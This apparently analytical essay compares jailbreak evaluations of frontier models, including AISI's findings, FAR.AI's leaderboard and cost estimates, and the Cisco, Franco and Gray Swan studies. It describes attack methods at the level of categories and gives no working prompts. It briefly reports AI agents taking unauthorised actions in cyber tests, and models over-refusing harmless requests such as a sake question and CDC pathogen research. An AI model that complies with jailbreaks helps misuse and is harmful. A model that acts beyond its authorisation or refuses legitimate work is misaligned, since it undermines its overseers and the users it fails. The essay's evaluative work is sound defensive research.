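AISI has published few jailbreak results since July. Its list of safeguards research, which runs to 23 November 2026, contains no jailbreak test of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or a later Fable model. Its September post on Astra covers attacks that the model carried out in simulations without being asked, which is a different problem from jailbreaking. AISI may have run tests that it did not list, since its findings on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 all appeared in developers' system cards.

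Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This statement does not rule out less severe jailbreaks, and it comes from the model's developer.

AISI has also lost some access. Ticong, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its September release, which caused concern within the UK government. It is unclear from the report whether AISI separately tested the safeguards on Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model.

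Ticong found no explanation for the decision. Weeks earlier, AISI had reported that AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions in its cyber tests, 17 of them involving Mythos 5, and Anthropic had paused some external cyber evaluations. These events may have contributed to the decision, as may the fact that only selected US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. The Cabinet Office said that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic. Because the arrangement is voluntary, a developer can decide which of its models AISI examines before launch, so AISI can keep an unbroken record of results only if the companies continue to consent.

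### Has every tested system been broken?

In the summary of its Trends Report, AISI wrote that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. In the chapter on safeguards, it wrote that it had found universal jailbreaks in all of them, which is a much stronger claim because a vulnerability could be a minor flaw.

Outsiders can't easily check either claim. AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems by December 2025, but that total covers all its research, including tests of scientific knowledge and hacking skill. It didn't name the models in its safeguards results, so it's unclear how many systems "every" refers to. That claim also doesn't distinguish between an open-weight model that can be jailbroken in 20 minutes and a closed one that takes an expert a full working day.

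GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 add to the record, though OpenAI's account covers only cyber jailbreaks. Fable 5 fits the weaker claim because AISI got past its safeguards on single questions, but on the evidence available at launch, it did not fit the stronger one.

That doesn't make Fable 5 a counterexample, because a failed search for a jailbreak shows only that the testers needed more time, skill or information than they had. FAR.AI's testers, for example, found no working prompt for GPT-5.6 Sol within their budget, but AISI found universal jailbreaks for it with more help.

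A failed search can be used to estimate a lower bound on m, the average time to a jailbreak. Under the constant-chance assumption, the probability of finding nothing in T hours is e^(−T/m), which falls to 5% when T is about three times m. If AISI's few hours and two days came to 20 hours of work, the lack of a universal jailbreak would rule out, with 95% confidence, only an average below about seven hours, barely more than the six hours for GPT-5.5. To show that the average is at least 100 expert hours, testers would have to work for about 300 hours and find nothing.

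By the same arithmetic, 1,000 unsuccessful hours in the bug bounty would imply an average of more than 330 hours. But the contestants varied in skill, worked with limited tools and mostly attacked a different model, so their hours aren't equivalent to AISI's. The bounty and the private firms' results make it more plausible that Fable 5 was unusually hard to break, but they don't show that a well-equipped team would have failed.

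The claim that "every system has been broken" would be more informative if it included how many hours the expert testers had, what access they were given and which tasks a jailbreak had to complete. A system that withstood 300 hours of testing under such conditions would be an exception to AISI's record, even though someone might break it with another 100 hours.

AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems are still useful because they can delay the point at which dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available, giving society time to prepare. If a jailbreak takes an expert one working day to develop, the safeguards add little delay for a well-funded group, which can hire the expert. They are a much bigger obstacle for people who lack the skill to develop a jailbreak themselves, as long as nobody publishes one they can copy.

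## FAR.AI's leaderboard and its minimal standard

AISI's expert hours are hard to compare across developers because the testers' time and access differed from model to model. In July 2026, FAR.AI avoided this problem by running one fixed list of attacks against four companies' leading models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) reports that the attacks produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The paper also estimates what a universal jailbreak costs to find and proposes a minimum standard for all frontier models.

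### From 67 building blocks to 1,500 attacks

The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and added a few of their own. They adapted most of the public ones because developers tend to block the exact wording of widely shared prompts. Twenty-three of the techniques can carry a harmful request by themselves, 21 add context or pressure, 17 change the form of the text, and 6 are scripted follow-up messages. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that many of the most effective techniques aren't technical and resemble social engineering. Few of them succeed alone, so attackers combine them.

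The 67 techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Software drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer specified 500 more. Both sets were spread about evenly over the 23 main techniques, so the expert couldn't just refine one favourite technique.

Each attack had to obtain answers to harmful requests in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. There were 360 requests, 72 per domain. Half were technical questions that the researchers considered dangerous whatever the motive, and half stated a harmful aim openly. A jailbroken DeepSeek model drafted most of them, and outside specialists reviewed the technical half. The specialists partly disagreed about chemistry and explosives, where legitimate work can involve the same questions. When the researchers asked the tested models to classify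 all 360 requests, the models either blocked each request or labelled it harmful, except for one that Grok 4.5 let through.

Trying every attack on every request with four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts, so the researchers tested in three stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests in each domain, and it advanced in that domain if it succeeded on at least four. They then tried it on 24 new requests, and it again had to succeed on at least half. They tried the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the domain, and counted an attack as universal in that domain if it succeeded on at least 54, or 75%.

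The small first stage probably lost few good attacks. If all requests in a domain are equally difficult, an attack that works on 75% of them has a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four out of eight, while one that works on 25% has an 11% chance.

Gleave explains that different domains attract different kinds of attacker, since people who write ransomware rarely build bombs. A technique that works only in cybersecurity is therefore still useful to some attackers. Like Willison, he thinks there is a case that the field pays too much attention to universal jailbreaks.

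### Two models with many weaknesses and two with none found

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |

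The expert's set was half the size of the random one, so the raw counts understate how much skill helped. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. Someone with this red-teamer's knowledge would usually have needed only a few tries to find such an attack against either model.

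The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses that random search had found. Across the ten combinations of these two models and the five domains, where random search succeeded more often, the expert generally did too (a rank correlation of 0.93).

The two models were less vulnerable in biology, where Timm and colleagues list no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. Filtering may explain this. When the researchers sent plain requests, with no jailbreak, Google's system rejected at least 97% of the biology requests before they reached Gemini, but none of the cyber requests. SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, rejected more than 80% of the biology requests at this stage and none of the cyber ones. Both companies evidently knew how to build such a filter but had applied it mainly to biology.

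Gleave says developers began with biology because their voluntary commitments focused on it, and that good safeguards take about a year to develop. He also thinks the line between harmful and harmless requests is clearer in biology than in chemistry. But blocking requests before they reach the model is only one possible defense. OpenAI's system let nearly all the plain chemistry requests through to GPT-5.6 Sol, yet no attack became universal in chemistry, so later layers must have stopped them.

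Newer models were not always safer. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal in biology against Grok 4.3, and none were against Grok 4.5. But in the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more of them overall. When the researchers made each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 answered 15 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Fable 5 answered none.

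Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also withstood all 1,500 attacks, so the strong results for Anthropic and OpenAI did not depend on their newest releases.

### Calculating the cost of a jailbreak

The $58 and $278 figures are averages. FAR.AI divided what it spent on random search against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which implies it spent about $3,650 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, so in Appendix B of the paper, FAR.AI also estimates the cost for someone who tests attacks in random order and stops at the first universal one.

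This attacker screens each candidate on eight requests and gives the full test only to those that succeed on at least four. The full test takes 103 attempts, enough to distinguish a 75% success rate from an 85% one with reasonable confidence. The eight screening attempts count towards the 103, which leaves 95. The expected cost is then

c × (8 + 95s) × (n/W) × R

Here c is the price of one attempt and s is the share of candidates that pass the screen. Of the n candidates in the pool, W are expected to pass both tests, so the attacker works through n/W candidates on average. R corrects for near-duplicates and is at least 1.

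Timm and colleagues don't report the cost per attempt, c, but they made at least 40,000 attempts in the random search against Grok 4.5. If all of the $3,650 went on attempts, each cost at most about 9 cents. For chemistry, they estimate that giving every candidate the full test would cost an attacker $719, which at 9 cents an attempt pays for 103 attempts on each of about 78 candidates. The screen reduces the cost to $102, which implies that about 7% of candidates pass it and that the average candidate takes about 14.6 attempts (78 × 14.6 × $0.09 ≈ $102).

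The correction R depends on how many building blocks the successful attacks share. Suppose two equally good attacks each consist of three blocks and share two of them. Together they use four different blocks, so their overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. The formula counts them as 1.33 separate attacks instead of 2, so R is 1.5 and the estimated cost rises by half. If the two attacks were identical, R would be 2.

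Timm and colleagues reason that ten unrelated weaknesses leave a model more exposed than ten versions of one weakness do. That is true for a developer trying to repair the model. It is less convincing as a measure of this attacker's effort, because the attacker draws candidates at random and is as likely to hit one of ten near-copies as one of ten unrelated attacks.

The choice of formula also changes which domain looks weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists cybersecurity as the domain where Grok 4.5 is cheapest to break, at $24 per jailbreak. For an attacker who screens first, the estimated cost is $206, the highest of the four domains in which Grok 4.5 broke. The order of the models is much more stable. The researchers varied the size of the screen, the 75% threshold and other settings, and Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

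FAR.AI also claims in its launch post that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested. FAR.AI's own data show that this is wrong, because $58 is the cost of developing an attack that is universal in at least one domain, and no attack was universal in biology.

### What zero successes can show

Failed attacks put an upper limit on how common working ones are, much as AISI's hours of unsuccessful attempts put one on how easy Fable 5 is to break. If a share p of all combinations were universal jailbreaks, n randomly chosen combinations would all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n (the "rule of three"). With no successes in 1,000 random attacks, FAR.AI can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of combinations are universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

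The search makes it unlikely that working attacks are common, but 0.3% of 100 million combinations is 300,000, so a very large number could still work. The search also covers only combinations of these 67 techniques.

For the lower bound on cost, Timm and colleagues replace W in the formula with 3, the largest number of successes still plausible after a search that found none. An attacker with 1,000 candidates would then work through about 333 on average. If each candidate took the full 103 attempts, the attacker would make about 34,300 attempts, so a total cost of $14,200 implies about 41 cents per attempt.

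An attacker who screened candidates first would need far fewer attempts. If almost no candidate passed the screen, 333 candidates would take about 2,700 attempts and cost about $1,100 at the same price. But the paper gives $14,200 for all four models, including Grok 4.5 in biology, whether or not the attacker screens. The bound therefore seems to assume that every candidate gets the full test.

That makes the "over a hundredfold" gap between models less certain, because the low figures come from cheaper methods than the high one. Without screening, a universal jailbreak cost an estimated $719 to $954 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding biology. On that basis, the bound is 15 to 20 times the cost for Grok and roughly 2 to 7 times the cost for Gemini. The experiment doesn't establish the true gap, which could be much larger because nobody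 knows what a jailbreak of the other two models would have cost this way.

The bound is also an average, although the paper describes it as the least an attacker would have to spend. If 0.3% of candidates worked, about a quarter of attackers would find a working one within their first 100.

### How reliable was the grading?

Three automated graders, all based on the small model GPT-5.4-mini, scored every reply. One checked whether the reply complied with the request, another checked whether it addressed the attacker's actual goal, and the third measured its coverage of a list of harmful details prepared for that request. A reply counted only if it satisfied all three, which excludes answers that sound cooperative but contain only safety advice. Many newer models give such answers instead of refusing.

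FAR.AI's own red-teamers labelled 600 replies to check the software graders, and the graders agreed with them on 86.0%. Reviewers then relabelled the 84 disagreements without seeing either verdict, which raised the agreement to 89.0%. This second pass could only raise the figure, because the reviewers didn't revisit the replies on which the red-teamers and the software had agreed. After the relabelling, the graders were found to have wrongly flagged 2.3% of the replies that were not jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of those that were.

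False alarms on that scale can't explain hundreds of universal jailbreaks, because an attack that never worked would score about 2%, far below the 75% threshold. Missed jailbreaks matter more. If the graders missed 23.6% of each attack's successes, an attack that worked on every request would score only about 76%. Many attacks that worked on 80% or 90% of requests would fall below the threshold, so the published counts are probably too low.

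The problem is worst in biology, where the graders missed 33% of real jailbreaks. If those misses were spread evenly, even an attack that always worked would usually fail to qualify as universal. The graders did recognise 10 universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, so the misses can't be spread that evenly. Still, the absence of universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker evidence of security than it appears.

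There is less reason to doubt the results for Anthropic and OpenAI. The human check included 200 replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after the second review none was judged a real jailbreak. Both models are older than the two at the top of the leaderboard, but the check gave no sign that the graders had missed a large number of successful jailbreaks.

Neither the graders nor the red-teamers checked whether the answers were correct. Gleave describes an ETH Zurich study in which jailbreaking cut a model's accuracy by up to 92%, and newer work by Anthropic researchers that found almost no loss in recent models. He concludes that developers shouldn't rely on jailbreaks to make a model less capable.

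### Static attacks and the companies' replies

Every attack in the study was static, meaning that its follow-up messages were fixed in advance and did not change in response to a refusal. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because they take many more attempts, even though it expects them to work better against strong defenses. AISI's experts, who did adapt their attacks, broke both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave thinks a determined expert could break Anthropic's and OpenAI's models within weeks.

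The researchers also used only a chat interface, without tools or long tasks in which a model acts on its own. They could test whether a model would explain a cyberattack, but not whether it would carry one out. The settings also differed slightly between models. In the first stage, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at medium reasoning, while the other two ran at high. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference put the two models that withstood the attacks at a disadvantage.

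The dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they leave out the work of building it. Nobody is offering to sell a jailbreak at these prices. FAR.AI regards the figures as a measure of relative difficulty.

Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, said the results "should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security", because jailbreaks differ in severity. He is right that the leaderboard counts each universal jailbreak equally and doesn't measure how much any would help an attacker. But each one obtained detailed answers to at least 54 requests about weapons or cyberattacks, so they can't all be trivial. His objection also doesn't explain why the same attacks failed against two competitors.

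Anthropic credited its result to sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI did not respond to a journalist's request for comment. xAI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), which SpaceXAI issued under its older name a month before the leaderboard, says it focuses particularly on malicious use and jailbreaks. Forkast reports that the company then released Grok 4.5 without a model card or any safety benchmarks, so outsiders had no company figures to compare with FAR.AI's.

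The security company F5, using a different test, reached a similar view of two of these models, placing Fable 5 at the top of its August security ranking and Grok 4.5 at the bottom (F5, 2026). Grok's standing may have changed since then, because a later table in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 third. FAR.AI's July results cover neither Grok 4.7 nor Gemini 4 Argon. December results from Gray Swan's tracker, which includes newer models, showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, iAfrica reports. FAR.AI's test applies little pressure of that kind, because its attacks are fixed and include at most one follow-up message.

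### A floor built from existing defenses

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* states that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, is meant to define only the lowest acceptable level. To meet it, a developer must deploy safeguards that stop attackers from reliably getting practical help with weapons of mass harm or cyberattacks by using any catalogued jailbreak or any readily discoverable combination of them.

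The standard specifies which attacks a system must withstand and leaves the choice of defenses to the developer. FAR.AI recommends several defenses that companies already use and have described publicly, including filters on requests and answers, probes of the model's internal activity, and monitors that read its reasoning. Gleave would start with the reasoning monitors because, he says, a jailbroken model usually still writes in its reasoning about the harmful thing it is going to do. He is more cautious about probes, because several defenses that rely on the same internal signals may fail together.

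A single reliable jailbreak from the catalogue is enough to fail the standard, and it proves that the model is open to a known attack. Other companies' models withstand the same attack, so the developer can't claim that nobody knows how to stop it. Even if perfect resistance is impossible, the developer has no excuse for falling below what its competitors have achieved.

A pass shows only that these static attacks did not work reliably in these domains, and FAR.AI says that passing doesn't make a model secure. A partial weakness can also go unrecorded, because an attack that succeeds on 53 of a domain's 72 requests does not count as universal.

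The test also doesn't penalise a model for refusing too much. All 360 requests are harmful, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. This matters for Fable 5, which launched with an unusually wide safety margin and whose system blocked every plain request before it reached the model. When Gleave once asked it how sake is fermented, it treated this as a biology question and switched him to a weaker model. A developer could pass the standard by copying that margin, but its model would be less useful to honest users. Gleave doubts that wide margins can work in cybersecurity, because they would block programming work that many customers pay for.

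FAR.AI says developers can meet the standard "simply" by adopting known defenses. They may not need new science, but FAR.AI also says the strongest safeguards took more than a year of repeated testing and improvement. A company that started in July 2026 might not meet the standard until well into 2027, and FAR.AI plans to raise it as attacks and defenses develop.

The first version of the standard also doesn't rank open-weight models, because FAR.AI is still working out a fair way to judge them. It tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. Their developers can't meet the standard by adding filters, because users can run the models without them. An attacker blocked by a company that meets the standard could switch to one of these models.

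FAR.AI suggests that governments could make the standard a condition of public contracts. A buyer could reasonably reject a model that fails, but would learn little from a pass unless the model were tested against new attacks. Before publication, FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted version of its findings so that they could fix the weaknesses. A developer that blocks only the attack combinations in those findings would do better on a repeat of the July test without being much harder to jailbreak.

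## Tests that rank the same models differently

In July 2026, two reports appeared to disagree about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that the model held against every attack that FAR.AI tried. OpenAI wrote in its own safety document that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its tests.

Both results can be true, because FAR.AI ran fixed attacks through a chat interface, while AISI's experts adapted their attacks, had inside information about the safeguards and tried long tasks. The two groups may also have tested different versions. OpenAI was repairing its safeguards between AISI's rounds of testing, so FAR.AI's version may already have blocked the attacks AISI had reported.

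The version tested can't fully explain the different results, because AISI kept getting through after repairs. Adaptation and inside information probably mattered more, but nobody has published a test that separates these factors. AISI's experts could repeat their attacks without the inside information, or FAR.AI's list could be run against the version AISI had. Until then, FAR.AI's result is the better guide to what an attacker could do by recombining known techniques, while AISI's is the better guide to what a skilled team could do if it knew how the safeguards work.

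### One message or several

Rankings can change even when one team runs all the tests. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 closed models from five companies. The work was done for Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems and so benefits when customers worry about the models they use. Each model received 2,006 single-message prompts and, on average, about 466 attacks in which the attacker could send several messages and adapt to the replies. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against some of the models.

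| Model | Single message | Several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Nova Micro | 65% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite ranked fourth-worst of the 15 models on single messages and best on longer attacks. The five Claude models failed 2–4% of the time on single messages and 11–16% on longer attacks. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 failed at nearly the same rate on single messages, but GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often on longer attacks, a gap too large to be explained by chance. Nova 2 Lite's lead over Opus 4.5 is less certain. With about 466 attacks per model, chance could produce a difference of three points, and the attacks came from fewer than 100 conversations per model, so they weren't fully independent.

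The Nova results also show that the two tests differed in more than the number of messages. An attacker who can send several messages can always start with the one that works best alone, so extra messages can't make a model safer. Nova Micro's drop from 65% to 31% must have another cause, most likely different requests or different ways of asking. The same differences may have inflated some of the increases, so it's hard to say how much of Gemini 3 Pro's jump from 18% to 73% came from the extra messages.

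Many of the successes were also fairly mild. Single-message attacks worked most often on hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. Longer attacks succeeded 61% of the time on murder, 48% on branded content and 4% on bomb threats, with no more than 75 attacks on each subject across all 15 models. Conley and Chang deliberately included difficult prompts and warn that the rates don't estimate real-world harm. The 11% success rate for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 is therefore not an estimate of how often it helps with weapons requests.

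Attack success depended much less on the strategy than on the model. Averaged over all the models, success rates ran from 20% for gradual escalation to 30% for role play. Within each strategy, success rates against the easiest and hardest models to break differed by at least 79 percentage points.

Turning on reasoning cut the success rate of longer attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast from 88% to 43%. Without reasoning, Grok was the easiest model in the study to break, but with reasoning it was much harder to break than Gemini 3 Pro. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* describes the non-reasoning setting as Grok's default, so many customers may have been using the weaker version without knowing it. This result covers only one model, and reasoning may not help others as much.

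Cisco tested the models without the content filters that finished products can put around them. Amy Chang told Help Net Security that such guardrails reduce risk without eliminating it, and that the underlying model "sets the floor" for any product built on it. Filters matter more than that description suggests. The drop from 86% to 4.4% that Anthropic reported for its first classifiers was bigger than most of the gaps between models in Cisco's table. A weak model with a good filter could easily be harder to exploit than a stronger model without one.

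Cisco's researchers also got potentially dangerous answers about biology from the consumer products ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*. AISI's experts needed hours against the best-defended systems, but they were looking for a technique that worked across a range of requests, which is much harder than getting a single worrying answer.

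### Thousands of harmful requests

The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested two Claude models with a method that produced much more alarming numbers. An open-weight model without refusals served as the attacker, starting from a list of 7,826 harmful requests. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reported 1,620 harmful answers from Claude Opus 4.8 and 702 from Fable 5.

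The attacker tried most requests several times by different methods, and each success counted separately. Dividing 1,620 by 7,826 gives about a fifth, but this is not the share of requests that Opus 4.8 complied with.

| Method | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Search through many rewordings, guided by the replies | 901 of 7,826 | 477 of 7,826 |
| Repeated rewriting of one prompt after each refusal | 347 of 4,346 | 162 of 3,766 |
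| One persuasive rewording, with no feedback | 287 of 7,826 | 42 of 7,826 |
| Fixed disguises, six per request | 85 of 46,956 | 21 of 46,956 |

Attacks succeeded in 2.4% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 1.1% on Fable 5. These averages aren't very informative, because the fixed disguises made up 70% of the attempts and almost never worked. The share of requests that the attacker eventually got answered is more useful. For Opus 4.8, that share is between 12% and 21% (901 to 1,620 requests), depending on how often different methods succeeded on the same request. For Fable 5, it is between 6% and 9%. A fault stopped the repeated-rewriting test of Fable 5 about halfway through the list of subjects, so its figures might have been higher in a complete run.

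The counts also depend on how the answers were judged. In the first edition, an answer counted as harmful if two of three AI judges agreed. One judge confirmed 99–100% of the answers it received, so in practice an answer needed only one more vote. Franco later switched to five judges, required four votes, and got 1,315 harmful answers for Opus 4.8 and 620 for Fable 5. Both figures could still be too low, because the judges received only answers that a simpler scorer had already flagged.

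The requests covered ten broad areas, from insults and copyright to malware and the sexual exploitation of children. Of the 477 successful searches against Fable 5, 105 were in an area that includes medical, legal and financial advice, 102 concerned child safety, and only three concerned cybersecurity. The child-safety failures are serious regardless of the average. But the total counts each one the same as bad financial advice, and the study doesn't establish how much any answer would help someone cause harm.

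It is less clear which safeguards were active. Franco reached both models through a commercial gateway and did not try to reproduce the filters and monitoring of a finished product. However, in the revised edition's comparison, Fable 5 returned an empty reply to 44% of attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's classifiers may have caused some of these empty replies by blocking the attempts. Almost no cybersecurity attempts succeeded, which fits that explanation because Anthropic had set an unusually wide safety margin there.

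With empty replies excluded, the search succeeded almost equally often against the two models, in 10.1% of cases for Opus 4.8 and 9.7% for Fable 5. Franco concludes that most of Fable 5's advantage against this method came from answering less often. That still helps security, since an attacker gains nothing from an empty reply. It would be a drawback if the model also gave empty replies to harmless requests, but the test didn't check this because its list contained no harmless requests.

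These results are consistent with reports that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. To count as universal, FAR.AI required a single attack to work on 75% of the requests in a domain. Franco's attacker wrote new prompts for each request, and its best result against Fable 5 in any area was 13.7%. Someone who wanted one particular answer would fail about 15 times in 16 with this search, although someone who would accept any harmful answer could collect hundreds.

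Both studies found that fixed attacks failed almost completely against the two Claude models. Franco's other results show what a test limited to fixed attacks can miss. He also makes the stronger claim that adaptive attacks beat static ones "decisively", but his revised edition weakens it. Against Fable 5.1, which that edition adds, a single persuasive rewording succeeded 7.6% of the time, nearly as often as the full search at 8.8%.

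### Comparisons across countries and companies

In September 2025, CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. Differences in judging are unlikely to explain so large a gap. But blocking a well-known technique is weak evidence of how long an expert would need to find a new one. R1-0528 is also open-weight, so filters around DeepSeek's own service would not cover every copy. CAISI belongs to a government that sees China as a rival in AI, so it would be useful for other testers to repeat the comparison.

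The agency has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a test that the center developed with the company Scale AI, consisting of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. About 30 leading models answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The models usually answered even when they identified a question as one that might be dangerous. Most jailbreak tests count an answer without checking whether it is correct, so a model that complies but gets the chemistry wrong can look as dangerous as one that gets it right.

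In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. OpenAI reported that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 resisted its jailbreaks less well than its own reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse more readily than Claude did. The findings don't conflict, because they concern different OpenAI models, but a reader who saw only one could easily get the wrong idea about which company was ahead. Each company had relaxed some of its external safeguards for the exercise, so the results reflected the models' training more than the products on sale. The models are now old, and the exchange matters mainly as a precedent for rivals testing each other.

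Gray Swan's December 2026 tracker is much more current. It tests 54 models for chemical and biological misuse, using both single messages and longer conversations. The questions stay private so that developers can't train on them. In a single attempt, the chance of getting help with chemical weapons was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%.

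Google does better on prompt injection. iAfrica reports that Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate and Gemini 4 Carbon the next lowest, at 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. These are different Gemini models from the one above, and their rates are for 15 attacks rather than one. If attempts were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% per attempt in chemistry would grow to about 19% over 15 attempts. Even in the same unit, the two scores would measure different dangers. The prompt-injection score is relevant to a company whose AI agent reads incoming email, and the misuse score to a government worried about chemical weapons.

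Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also develops safety benchmarks with Nvidia, one of the developers it ranks. This has not obviously helped Nvidia, whose Nemotron 3.5 Super VL came last on prompt injection.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A comparison of models is fair only if attackers have the same skill, budget, number of attempts and familiarity with each model. The people who wrote the prompts for Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a leaderboard retired in January 2025, had practised mainly on Llama 2, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Scale AI acknowledged that this could have made those models look weaker, because the testers knew their faults, or stronger, because their developers might have trained on earlier attacks. Similarly, Franco's study used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5, so some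 of Fable 5.1's apparent weakness relative to Fable 5 may reflect a better attacker.

Comparisons also have to use the same harmful requests and report results separately for each subject. In Franco's revised edition, the search through rewordings obtained harmful cybersecurity answers from Fable 5.1 in 1.1% of cases and from Opus 4.8 in 11.4%, but Fable 5.1 did worse over all ten areas combined. A bank worried about malware and a school worried about harassment could reasonably choose different models based on the same study.

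Changing how answers are judged can reverse a ranking, even when the models and their answers stay the same. Franco compared Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 on 15,652 attempts each, then varied only how many of five judges had to agree that an answer was harmful.

| Votes needed | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5.1 | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 10.4% | 9.9% | Fable 5.1 |
| At least 3 | 8.7% | 9.4% | Opus 4.8 |
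| At least 4 | 5.8% | 8.2% | Opus 4.8 |
| All 5 | 1.4% | 4.1% | Opus 4.8 |

If one judge's vote is enough to count an answer as harmful, Opus 4.8 gave about 1,626 harmful answers and Fable 5.1 about 1,551, so Fable 5.1 looks slightly safer. If four votes are needed, Opus 4.8 gave 902 and Fable 5.1 gave 1,282, so Opus 4.8 looks clearly safer. The order changes because the judges disagreed much more about Opus 4.8. They gave one to three votes to 724 of its answers, compared with 269 of Fable 5.1's. The difference at one vote is small enough to be chance, but a leaderboard that showed only ranks would still put Fable 5.1 first.

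Human readers can make the opposite mistake, marking a harmful answer as safe because they read only its first lines. Franco read a sample of the answers that all five judges had marked as harmful. About a fifth opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing, but most of these went on to supply the harmful content.

Testers also need to use the same interface, settings and version, and a model's name doesn't guarantee any of these. A chat test can't show what a model would do with tools, and changing Grok's reasoning setting alone moved its score by 45 points. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its test of biology safeguards change from one day to the next. SecureBio takes this as evidence that developers keep modifying the safeguards. Two teams that test the same model a week apart may therefore be testing different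 systems, so they should at least publish their test dates.

These comparisons are unfair to a developer that works to keep its model useful unless testers also count how often each model refuses harmless requests. Digital Trends reports that Claude's restrictions hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were studying a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. In FAR.AI's and Franco's tests, a restriction like that could only improve a model's score. Testers could correct for this by sending every model the same harmless questions from biologists, programmers and other professionals, on the same day and with the same settings as the attacks. They could then publish each model's refusal rate alongside its rate of successful attacks.

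## Mythos-class hacking ability: new risk or shared risk

When Anthropic defended Fable 5 in June 2026, it argued that other models could produce everything in Amazon's report. If other models could also match Mythos-class hacking in general, a jailbreak of one such model would add little danger, because attackers could get the same help elsewhere. Whether they could depended on the month, the task and which other models they had access to.

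### Risk with the model and risk without it

In the 2024 debate over open-weight models, both sides argued about marginal risk, the difference between the risk with a model available and the risk without it. A model that repeats information found in any library has a low marginal risk, even if its answers look alarming.

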